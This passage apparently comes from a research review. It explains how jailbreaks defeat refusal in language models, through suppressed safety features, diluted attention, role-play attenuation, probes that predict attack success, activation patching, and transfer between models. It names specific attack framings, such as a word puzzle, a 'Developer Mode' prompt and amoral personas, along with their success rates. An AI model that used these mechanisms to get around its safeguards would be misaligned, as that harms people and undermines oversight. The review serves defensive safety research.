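A weak signal along the refusal direction shows that a jailbreak has affected refusal, but not how. Examining individual features gives more detail. A feature becomes active only when its total input passes a threshold. The input may fall short because the prompt contains little that activates the feature, or because other active features suppress it by lowering its input.

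Suppose a feature that promotes refusal has a threshold of 2, and a harmful request gives it a drive of 5. If other features suppress it by 1, its total input is 4 and it is active. If they suppress it by 4, its total input is 1 and it is inactive. The feature is also inactive on a gardening question that gives it a drive of 1 with no suppression. Removing the suppression would reactivate the feature on the harmful request but not on the gardening question.

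Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic traces these inputs. They use transcoder features in place of the feed-forward blocks and freeze the model's attention patterns on one prompt. The input to a feature $t$ is then a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its direct connection to $t$. A negative weight means $s$ suppresses $t$. The full sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and the transcoder's errors.

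The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, normally includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss the cause of a reply that depends on a feature being inactive. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so it is hard to know which ones to check.

### A default that other features inhibit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of suppression, though it concerns missing knowledge rather than harmful requests. When asked which sport a person with an unfamiliar name played, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, declined to guess. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and part of their input came from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining seems to be the default.

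When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered. Artificially activating the known-answer features for the unfamiliar name made the model pick an apparently random sport. The same inhibition can cause errors without any intervention. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he hadn't written, apparently because his name was familiar enough to inhibit the "can't answer" features.

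These circuits are only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to raise activations well above natural levels to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

The same model refuses harmful requests through a different mechanism. Features for particular dangers, which the model mostly learned in pretraining, activate more general "harmful request" features, and these promote refusal. The general features probably formed during fine-tuning, since transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This circuit is inactive unless features for particular dangers activate it, so the model can fail to refuse even when nothing suppresses the circuit.

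### Why one jailbreak began to work and then stopped

Lindsey and colleagues traced an attack that hid a dangerous word in a word puzzle and asked for instructions straight away. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence of instructions and then refused to continue.

The model had no representation of the whole word before writing it. Separate features each promoted some of the letters, which were combined only in the output. Until then, there was nothing to activate the features for dangerous requests.

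Once the word was in the reply, the model could read it, but it still didn't refuse. Two features that might have led to refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of the activation they had on a plain version of the request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not connected the dangerous word with the user's request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for making such a weapon at the position of the dangerous word. The "harmful request" features then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the word in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. The missing connection therefore mattered more than the missing word, although the added feature was set to ten times the level it later reached naturally, which could also have overcome some suppression.

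The model made the connection when it restated the task at the start of its explanation. Features for making the weapon were then about 80% as active as on the plain request. But the model had only about a 5% chance of refusing, because completing the explanation was much more probable, as the evidence on continuation predicts. When one word of the puzzle was changed, the model usually refused at this same point, so a small difference in wording can decide whether an attack works.

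The refusal came at the start of the next sentence, where features for a new sentence combined with features for a harmful request. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero, the model kept complying. When they also froze the attention patterns, it refused directly. So the sentence break seems to affect refusal by changing what the model attends to, an effect that attribution graphs don't explain.

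In this case, refusal was late mainly because the refusal features lacked input. The graph doesn't show why a feature is inactive, so it can't rule out that suppression also contributed. The example is also favourable, as Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Searching for suppressed safety features

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) searched systematically for suppressed safety features. They scored each feature on how strongly harmful requests drive it, how strongly other features suppress it, and how much refusal depends on it.

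For a feature $f$ and a prompt $P$, they define drive and suppression as

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar{r}(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\,\bar{a}_s(P).$$

The transcoder uses the vector $e_f$ to detect feature $f$, and $\bar{r}(P)$ is the residual stream at the feature's layer, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The sum covers the active features $s$ with a negative connection to $f$, and $\bar{a}_s(P)$ is the average activation of each.

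The third property, safety criticality, comes from an intervention. Swain and Dutta set the feature to zero on harmful requests that the model had refused and on which the feature was active. Criticality, $\text{SC}$, is the share of these requests that the model then answers. The full score, which they call counterfactual activation potential, is

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\,z_\gamma(f)\,\text{SC}(f),$$

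where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$ are the feature's average drive and suppression on refused requests, in standard deviations above or below the mean for the model's validated features. One feature in Qwen3 8B had a drive of 1.42, a suppression of 1.20 and a criticality of 0.499, which gives a score of 0.85.

Testing every feature this way would take too long, so the search first uses statistics to narrow the candidates. It multiplies each feature's average activation by the number of prompts on which the feature is active, separately for refused harmful prompts and benign ones. It keeps features that are active on at least ten refused prompts and whose product is at least 1.5 times as high for refused prompts as for benign ones. It then ranks them by the difference between their average activations on refused and benign prompts, divided by how much the activation typically varies from prompt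 to prompt, which lowers the rank of features whose high average comes from a few extreme cases. In Qwen3 8B, 35,831 features were active on at least one prompt, 1,080 passed the filters, and the top 50 went on to the intervention.

Swain and Dutta ran five open models on 86,157 prompts from WildJailbreak and used another model to label the replies. They counted a candidate as validated if removing it turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer.

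| Model | Type | Validated candidates | Highest criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Base | 47 of 50 | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Base | 50 of 50 | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Chat | 50 of 50 | 79.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Chat | 39 of 50 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Chat | 42 of 50 | 53.8% |

One changed reply in up to 100 trials is an easy threshold to meet, since almost any disturbance might overturn a borderline refusal. The highest rates are much harder to explain this way. However, two of the five are base models, and Gemma 2 2B often "refused" by deflecting or echoing the request, so its results may be weak evidence about trained refusal.

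Features with narrow roles seemed to affect refusals most. In a separate analysis of ten features in Gemma 2 2B, removing one associated with requests for confidential information changed 85.2% of refusals. Removing one that covered nearly every kind of harm changed 49.0%, perhaps because other features had the same function. If this holds in chat models, an attack could disable refusal for one kind of harm and leave it working for others. But the descriptions of these features are only approximate, because another language model wrote them from the requests whose refusals had changed.

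### What happens to these features during a jailbreak

Swain and Dutta tested whether real attacks suppress the features by using an automated method that rewrites a refused request until the model complies. The rewritten prompt asks for the same thing in another framing, such as fiction or technical documentation. They then compared each feature's activation and suppression on the original and rewritten prompts.

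In Qwen3 1.7B, suppression of the highest-scoring feature quadrupled, and its activation fell by 80%, from 59.6 to 11.9. In Qwen3 8B, suppression of the top two features more than tripled, and their activations fell by 60% and 55%. Across the three chat models, 20 of the 30 features compared became less active, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. Suppression fell for eight of the ten features that became more active.

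The pattern did not hold in the base model, Gemma 2 2B. Suppression rose between 3.2-fold and 6.6-fold for all ten features tested, but only three became less active. Another had an activation of 90.5 on both prompts, although its suppression rose 4.7-fold. Longer, more elaborate prompts may activate more features of every kind, including suppressors, so a rise in suppression need not lower a feature's activity.

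Comparing original and rewritten prompts can't separate suppression from the other effects of rewriting. Swain and Dutta therefore left refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activations of each feature's suppressors.

| Intervention | Change in the feature's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
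| Random active features in the same layers × 8 | −6% | 5% |

This is the best evidence that suppression can cause compliance, because neither the request nor its framing changed. It also suggests that suppression is only part of how the jailbreaks worked. Quadrupling the suppressors lowered a feature's activation by 35% on average, but the jailbreak that quadrupled suppression in Qwen3 1.7B coincided with an 80% drop. A loss of drive could explain the difference. The comparison is rough because the intervention began only at the last token of the prompt and the 35% is an average over many features.

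In Gemma 2 2B, returning one feature to its original activation restored refusal on only 27 of 182 jailbreak prompts (14.8%). Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features at once, so losing any one of them can break it but restoring one isn't enough. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, which fits this conclusion. But restoring the feature would also rarely work if its drop in activation were mostly a side effect of other changes caused by the new framing.

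### What the score leaves open

A more basic problem is that the score's measure of drive already includes suppression. The residual stream $\bar{r}(P)$ contains everything earlier features have written to it, including the suppressors' output. In the earlier example, with a drive of 5 and a suppression of 4, $\alpha$ would therefore be about 1 rather than 5. A low value could mean either weak drive or strong suppression, the two cases the score is meant to distinguish.

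The rise in $\gamma$ doesn't show how much of the drop in a feature's input comes from suppression, because $\gamma$ is a ratio and doesn't measure size. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a feature's drive from 5 to 3 and raises its suppression from 0.5 to 1. The total input falls from 4.5 to 2. Suppression has doubled, but it accounts for only 0.5 of the 2.5 drop.

Multiplying the standardised terms also gives a positive score when both are negative. Of the ten Gemma 3 4B features in the jailbreak comparison, the one with the highest score (0.35) had below-average drive ($-0.72$) and below-average suppression ($-0.68$). The comparison left out the four Gemma 3 4B features with the highest scores overall. High scores tended to go with large drops in activation, but the score does not always show that a feature is both strongly driven and strongly suppressed.

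The search can also miss the most thoroughly suppressed features. It only considers features that are active on at least ten refused prompts, so it would exclude any feature that other features always suppress completely.

Calling the candidates "safety features" is sometimes questionable too. In Qwen3 8B, the highest-scoring features wrote to the residual stream in a direction away from refusal and towards successful jailbreaks, yet removing them led to more harmful answers. They may affect refusal indirectly, or setting them to zero may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce.

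All of this depends on transcoders, which only approximate the model. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for the feed-forward blocks of a small 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Their transcoders write to several later layers and outperformed the single-layer kind that Swain and Dutta used. Unusual prompts are especially hard to approximate, which is a serious limitation for studying jailbreaks because many are unusual by design. In the graph for one disguised malware request, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, nearly everything at the disguised words was unexplained error.

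The connections between features are also incomplete. Swain and Dutta calculate them from fixed weights, which capture direct influence but omit effects that pass through a third feature or change what the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues tested predictions of this kind and found them fairly accurate a few layers after an intervention but much less accurate many layers later.

### How role-play weakens the path from harm to refusal

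In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for the break between recognising harm and refusing. Instead of relying on transcoders, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, put both into the same role-play text, and compared the activations. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at any point is the signal of harm that remains there.

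To measure how much of the signal survives, they compared the difference under role-play, $\delta$, with the difference for plain requests, $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the signal is as strong as it is on plain requests, and 0 means none of it remains along the original direction. For example, if $r = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = (0.6, 0.3)$, then $\rho$ is $3/25$, or 0.12.

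In late layers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, when role-play succeeded, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the post-instruction tokens, just before the reply. When the model refused despite the role-play, $\rho$ over the post-instruction tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Models can therefore still refuse after losing most of this signal, and compliance is associated with a fairly small further loss. Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation", and stress that it is a pattern across positions rather than an identified mechanism.

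For two of the three models, the plain prompts included a standard system message and the role-play prompts didn't, so the message could account for some of the difference. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with values of 0.80 and 0.11.

Adding the missing difference back to the activations just before the reply restored refusal on up to 100% of the successful attacks, though the researchers calculated the difference from the same requests. They tested corrections for individual parts of the role-play on separate requests, and the corrections still reduced harmful answers. But the correction for the fictional scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma, so much of its effect may have come from making the models more likely to refuse requests in general.

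The scenario and the instructions for the reply each had more effect when the other was present. Averaged over four models, adding a scenario to a prompt that already had the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. This helps explain why a framing that fails by itself can succeed as part of a longer prompt.

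In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in layer 15. Harmful compliance on separate requests fell by 56.2 points when they replaced these heads' outputs just before the reply with outputs from the same prompt without the scenario. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. With the scenario present, the heads might have stopped bringing in information about the harmful request, or they might have brought in information about the scenario that suppressed refusal. Replacing their outputs would reverse either effect, so the experiment does not distinguish between them.

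### Attention moving away from the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the loss of attention directly in *Attention Slipping*. They summed the attention from the prompt's last token to the harmful request, then divided it by the same sum for the request on its own. For example, if a head's attention to the request falls from 0.40 to 0.12, the ratio is 0.3.

Any extra text takes some attention, so Hu and colleagues fixed the length of an optimised string at 60 tokens and tracked the ratio as the search improved the string. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The added length can explain the initial drop to 0.8, but the further drop came from the choice of tokens. Results were similar in three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

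The evidence for other attacks is less direct. Hu and colleagues tested finished jailbreaks that used automatically written prompts or long lists of invented examples, replacing more and more of the text around the request with a placeholder. Attention to the request rose and the attacks succeeded less often. But replacing the text also removes its instructions, which would make the attacks fail even if attention had not changed.

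Hu and colleagues also tried to prevent jailbreaks by sharpening attention, which makes each head concentrate more on the tokens it already favours. Suppose a head gives the request a score of 2 and the surrounding text a score of 1. The request gets 73% of the attention, and doubling both scores raises its share to 88%. If the scores are the other way round, the request's share falls from 27% to 12%. They recognise that sharpening could therefore work either by restoring attention to the request, so that the model refuses, or by drawing so much attention away from the request that the model doesn't give the harmful answer.

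On prompts that had all succeeded before, sharpening cut the average success rate to 51%, with rates from 28% in Gemma to 75% in Mistral 7B. The result doesn't show which of the two effects was responsible. A successful jailbreak must also leave the model enough information about the request to answer it, so a general loss of attention is a less convincing explanation than a loss in the particular heads that carry information about harm. A median over all heads can't distinguish between the two.

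### Rival causes or steps in one process

These accounts mostly describe different points in the same process. Attention brings information about the request to the tokens before the reply, where it can activate features that promote refusal. If the model attends less to the request, these features activate less strongly. Features activated by a fictional or technical framing can then suppress the remaining activation. Either change could produce the weaker signal of harm that Chowdhury and colleagues measured just before the reply.

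Lost drive and added suppression can silence different features, and they can also combine to silence the same one. For example, the feature with a drive of 5, a suppression of 1 and a threshold of 2 stays active if its drive falls to 4, which leaves a total of 3, or if suppression rises to 2.5, which leaves a total of 2.5. If both changes happen, the total is 1.5 and the feature falls silent. Such thresholds could also help explain why small changes in wording determine whether a jailbreak works.

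Attacks probably differ in how much they suppress safety features and how much they deprive them of the input that activates them. The puzzle that partly fooled Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have worked mainly through missing input, and optimised strings may do the same by drawing attention away from the request. The evidence for suppression is strongest for prompts that reframe the request. But the studies used different models and attacks, and none measured both causes on the same prompts. A direct comparison would take one successful jailbreak, restore attention to the request in one run and remove the suppression in another, and see which change brought back the refusal.

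## Explaining and predicting individual jailbreaks

Most of the internal evidence so far is averaged over many prompts, so it doesn't explain why one attempt worked and a similar one failed. A correct account of the causes should help explain such differences and, ideally, predict whether an attempt will succeed before the model replies. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tried to make such predictions for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500.

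The table gives the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer under the median method and under the most successful one.

| Model | Median method | Best method | What the best method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | Asks for an encyclopedia article |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | Invents a developer mode |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | Dictates the opening of the reply |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | Assigns an amoral character |
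| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | Dictates the opening of the reply |

On four of the five models, the typical method failed at least 90% of the time. The most effective method also varied by model.

### Predicting success from the prompt

Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the judge would find the reply to each jailbreak attempt harmful, using the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. One probe was linear. The other two, a small neural network with eight hidden units and a small transformer, can detect combinations of properties that no single direction captures. Half of the attempts in the data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

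When training and test attempts used the same attack methods, probes that averaged activations over all layers were right more than 80% of the time on the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. But a probe could reach such scores without detecting anything that makes a jailbreak work. If one method succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%, a probe that only identifies the method can be right 90% of the time. The same requests also recur under every method, so a random split lets a probe learn which requests are easy to jailbreak.

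Unfamiliar attacks are harder for the probes. For each of the ten most successful attack methods, Kirch and colleagues trained probes without examples of that method, then tested them on it. The probes often did worse than guessing, their average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and few exceeded 80%. They did consistently better only on Ministral, a model that Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning.

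They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. The result is evidence against one kind of common cause, a signal that looks the same under every attack and that a probe would learn from any nine of them. It is weaker evidence against a common cause in general, because if recognising the attack method is enough to score well in training, a probe may never learn a shared signal, even when the activations contain one.

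The labels also mix inability with refusal, because the judge counted vague or incoherent replies as unsuccessful, so even a perfect measure of refusal couldn't predict those labels. Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one attack usually counteracted other attacks. Both results could be right if attacks reach a similar final state in different ways.

### Changing activations to change the prediction

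To find out whether the probes had detected anything that affects behaviour, Kirch and colleagues altered activations in a middle layer until the probe predicted success, or until it predicted failure. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weight vector. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add, so they moved each activation $h$ in repeated small steps,

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},$$

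where $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from a target value and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They did this at every token of the prompt and the reply, on 100 plain harmful requests from another dataset. To avoid simply breaking the model, they chose the settings that did least damage to its score on a test of general knowledge.

Pushing the model's activations towards jailbreak success nearly doubled the share of requests that got a harmful answer, while pushing them towards failure worked about as well as supervised safety fine-tuning. Nonlinear probes produced larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, which Kirch and colleagues take as evidence that models encode the relevant features nonlinearly. However, the nonlinear method can move each token's activation in a different direction, which may explain part of its advantage.

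This test shows that altering what the probes detect can change whether a model complies. Because the requests contained no jailbreak, it does not show that real attacks succeed this way.

### Searching for the smallest change that restores refusal

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA (local, causal explanations), starts from a jailbreak that has already worked and looks for the fewest changes to the model's activations that would have made it fail, rather than predicting success. They took their prompts from the dataset that Kirch and colleagues built, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version. For Llama 3.1 8B, 225 pairs qualified.

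LOCA first matches tokens, because a jailbreak may be ten times as long as the plain request it contains. It repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until both have the same number, then pairs them in order. If the plain request had 10 tokens and the jailbreak had 100, each request token would be matched with ten jailbreak tokens. LOCA pairs the post-instruction tokens directly.

LOCA then needs to know which change would bring the model closest to refusing. It compares the probabilities for the first token of the reply under the plain request, $p_o$, and under the jailbreak, $p_j$, using the KL divergence between them. Trying every feature at every token would take far too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each possible patch from the slope:

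$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\right]\left[(h_{o,m(i)} - h_{j,i})^{\top} v\right].$$

Here $h_{j,i}$ is the activation at token $i$ of the jailbreak, $h_{o,m(i)}$ is the activation at the matching token of the plain request, and $v$ is the direction of one feature from a sparse autoencoder. The first bracket is the rate at which the divergence changes as the activation moves along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation in that direction. If the divergence falls by 2 per unit and the patch would move the activation by 1.5 units, the estimate is $-3$. If the divergence falls by 4 per unit for another feature, but the patch would move the activation by only 0.1 units, the estimate is $-0.4$, so LOCA would select the first feature.

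LOCA patches only the feature and token with the lowest estimate. It then runs the model from there, recalculates all the estimates and chooses again, up to 20 times. Recalculating matters because features overlap. Suppose two features carry the same signal and patching either one would lower the divergence by 3. If LOCA ranked features only at the start, it would patch both, although the second patch might not lower the divergence any further.

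The estimates were fairly accurate. Across 28,000 patches on Llama, the predicted and actual changes in divergence had a correlation of 0.81, and the errors were largest in layer 3, the earliest layer tested. The table shows roughly where in each model LOCA could generally restore refusal. Refusal counted as restored when the first token of the reply matched the first token of the original refusal.

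| Model | Layer | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 and later | 9 |

Two earlier methods often failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both to this task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they perform the tasks they were designed for. It still helps show which design choices matter. Both methods average the slope over all tokens and rank the features only once, and versions of LOCA with the same shortcuts also did worse on Gemma 2 2B.

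LOCA patched different tokens at different depths. In Llama's layer 3, it mostly patched tokens in the user's message. By layer 15, it tended to patch the post-instruction tokens, and almost every token it selected was punctuation or part of the template. This fits the evidence that attention gathers information about the request at those tokens before the model replies.

### The "Developer Mode" jailbreak

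Kumar and Ahuja examined one jailbreak prompt, which told Llama 3.1 8B it was running in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at the template token that introduces the assistant's turn. The other weakened a feature that responds to requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the user's message. The divergence from the refused request fell to 0.77 after the first patch and 0.04 after the second.

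They conclude that the jailbreak weakened a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. This is about as specific as explanations of a jailbreak get, and it agrees with the evidence that a prompt's framing can suppress safety features. LOCA doesn't distinguish a suppressed feature from one that received too little input.

The same jailbreak is much harder to understand in layer 3, where restoring refusal took five patches. The first four weakened a feature for generic text, one for newsletters and website logins, and, at two full stops, one for descriptions of chemical companies. The fifth strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions, and the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted this last feature. They also took the generic-text patch, applied at a word about fabricating answers, as a sign that the model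 treated fabrication as harmless, but the generic-text feature has no clear meaning, so the patch is weak evidence for that.

### What a restored refusal can explain

A patch can restore refusal just by making the model more likely to refuse in general, as Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for the fictional scenario may have done. LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens in the user's message at random, which strengthens this concern. They guess that most tokens of a plain harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so a patch from any of them would work. If so, some patches may add a general signal of harm rather than restore what the jailbreak removed from that token. Applying the same patches to a harmless request in the same "Developer Mode" framing would help distinguish these two effects.

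Judging refusal by the first token also causes errors. In 10.0% of the eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5% of those for Gemma 2, the refusal and the jailbroken reply began with the same word, which left LOCA almost no difference to correct. In one example, the model opened with a refusal and then gave a second, compliant answer in the "Developer Mode" voice. In another, the prompt asked for several numbered pieces of writing, and the reply began with the Roman numeral I, which looks the same as the "I" that begins many refusals.

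Kumar and Ahuja therefore also checked complete replies for 50 of the Llama pairs. After 20 patches, a judge found fewer successful jailbreaks with LOCA than with the earlier methods at every layer, so LOCA's advantage isn't just due to the first-token measure.

### Signals of harm and refusal during the reply

Replies that start with a refusal and then comply are easier to study by following them over time. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tracked activations token by token for seven attack methods on Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and looked for the attention heads that contribute most directly to the choice between words like "Sorry" and words like "Sure".

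Probes at the last token of the prompt classified most attacks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. He et al. interpret this as the attacks deceiving the model about harm, but in Llama 2 7B the probes reached nearly perfect accuracy only from about layer 10 on, so the earlier readings are less reliable. The attacks differed more in the last ten layers, where the probes still classified prompts that used code or nested fiction as safe but classified prompts from two automated methods, which write or evolve prompts, as harmful.

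In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows how active each head was at the end of the prompt. He et al. scaled the values so that 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's average on harmless ones.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1.00 | −0.08 |
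| Plain harmful requests | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rewriting inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Code (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Evolved templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

In He and colleagues' measurements of Llama 2 7B, only some attacks clearly suppressed refusal and strengthened agreement, although the paper concludes that every attack does both. Optimised strings and rewriting activated the agreement head but left the refusal head at full strength, while evolved prompts lowered refusal and barely activated agreement. Only nested fiction, code, and rewriting inside another task clearly had both effects. The pattern also varies by model, since rewriting inside another task left the refusal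 head fully active in Vicuna 7B.

Across prompts, the more an attack shifted these heads, the safer the prompt scored on the probe. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 in the five models, so the two measures share 41% to 62% of their variation. The method itself produces some of this agreement, because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to select the words and then used the words to select the heads. Both measures also describe the model's internal state, so a strong correlation between them doesn't show that either can distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

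The token-by-token records show the model complying in two ways. In an example with nested fiction, the refusal head was never strongly active, and the model's internal activity throughout the reply was much like that for a harmless request. In an example with an evolved prompt, the refusal head was active at first and the model began to refuse. The head's activity then faded, and the model gave the harmful answer. For the same shift in the heads, the probe scored prompts that led to an initial refusal as less safe than those the model answered directly.

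However, fading activity in the refusal head would be a poor warning sign on its own, because the head was also most active early in the reply when the model kept refusing plain harmful requests. Its activity may fade because it favours the word "Sorry", which is no longer needed once the model has apologised. He et al. suggest monitoring both the head's activity and the probe throughout a reply, which might catch harmful answers that follow a refusal.

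### Why some attacks transfer to other models

Another way to predict whether a jailbreak attempt will work on a model is to check whether it worked on a similar one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 attack methods with 313 harmful requests and had each model reply ten times to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. A judge scored the replies. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score over the ten replies, and its success depended on the highest score.

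Activations are awkward to compare directly between models because one model may use 2,048 numbers per token and another 4,096. Angell and colleagues instead compared which instructions had similar activations within each model. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model, took the activation at the prompt's last token four fifths of the way through the layers, and listed each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, their similarity is $50/150$, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare.

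For each pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a prompt that worked on the target had greater strength on the source than a prompt that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. No pair of highly similar models had a low value, but dissimilar pairs could have low or high ones. High similarity therefore seems to be a fairly reliable sign that attacks will transfer, but low similarity is much less informative.

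The paper's main text shows scatter plots but doesn't state what percentage of the variation similarity explains. In a talk, Angell called the correlation across all pairs loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama 70B. The tighter correlation could partly reflect the contrast between these closely related models and the rest.

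To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless instructions while keeping its own refusals of harmful ones. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models shared about 59 out of 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks against the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. The gain was small for the smaller models and larger for the larger ones.

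This is better evidence than the correlation, although imitation changes more than the arrangement of neighbours. Before training, a well-known role-play prompt worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had learned to imitate Llama's harmless replies, it began to refuse the prompt too. Transfer can therefore rise because attacks that never worked on the imitated model stop working on the imitating one. Angell saw this with only one kind of prompt and did not generalise from it.

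A listener at the talk objected that a model before refusal training and the same model after it would presumably represent harmless instructions almost identically, yet refuse very differently. Angell agreed that one could construct such a counterexample, but argued that this made it more striking to find any correlation with harmless prompts. The listener's case is realistic, given the evidence that safety fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Similarity on harmless prompts may work as a predictor mainly when both models have had comparable safety training.

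Angell and colleagues think that jailbreaks transfer between models because of a flaw in how models represent text, which goes deeper than safety training failing to generalise. But gaps in safety training could also cause transfer if similar models learned to refuse from similar examples, and models in one family often share training data. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts with a persona transfer far more often than ciphers, and attributes this to representations of ordinary language that models share. Ciphers may also fail to transfer because some models can't decode them well enough to answer.

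### Why internal attacks don't carry over

Two models can be similar in this way and still store information in different places. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks made directly on a language model's activations could jailbreak that model but failed on others. Its explanation is that models share the space of possible inputs, but each represents those inputs internally in its own way.

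Suppose one model represents harm along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0, 1)$, with all distances between prompts the same. Every prompt then has the same neighbours in both models, so the models are identical by Angell and colleagues' measure. But subtracting $(1, 0)$ from the activations reduces the harm represented in the first model and not in the second. For the same reason, a probe trained to predict jailbreaks from one model's activations can't simply be used on another, even if both are vulnerable to the same prompts.

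### What a good prediction would require

A useful test would exclude whole kinds of attack from the probe's training data, because training on several role-play prompts and testing on another mostly measures whether the probe recognises role-play. The test should also use new requests, since otherwise the probe can memorise which ones tend to succeed. It should compare the probe with a forecast based only on the attack method, the type of request and the model's past record. If the probe is no more accurate than that forecast, the activations may contain a cause of success without helping much to predict it.

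Accuracy is a misleading measure when most attempts fail. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed, the median for Llama 3.1 8B in Kirch and colleagues' data, and a probe correctly identifies 80% of successes and 80% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the probe would flag 32 of the 40 successes but also 192 failures, so only one in seven flagged attempts would be a success. The probe would be 80% accurate, while predicting that every attempt fails would be 96% accurate without identifying any successes.

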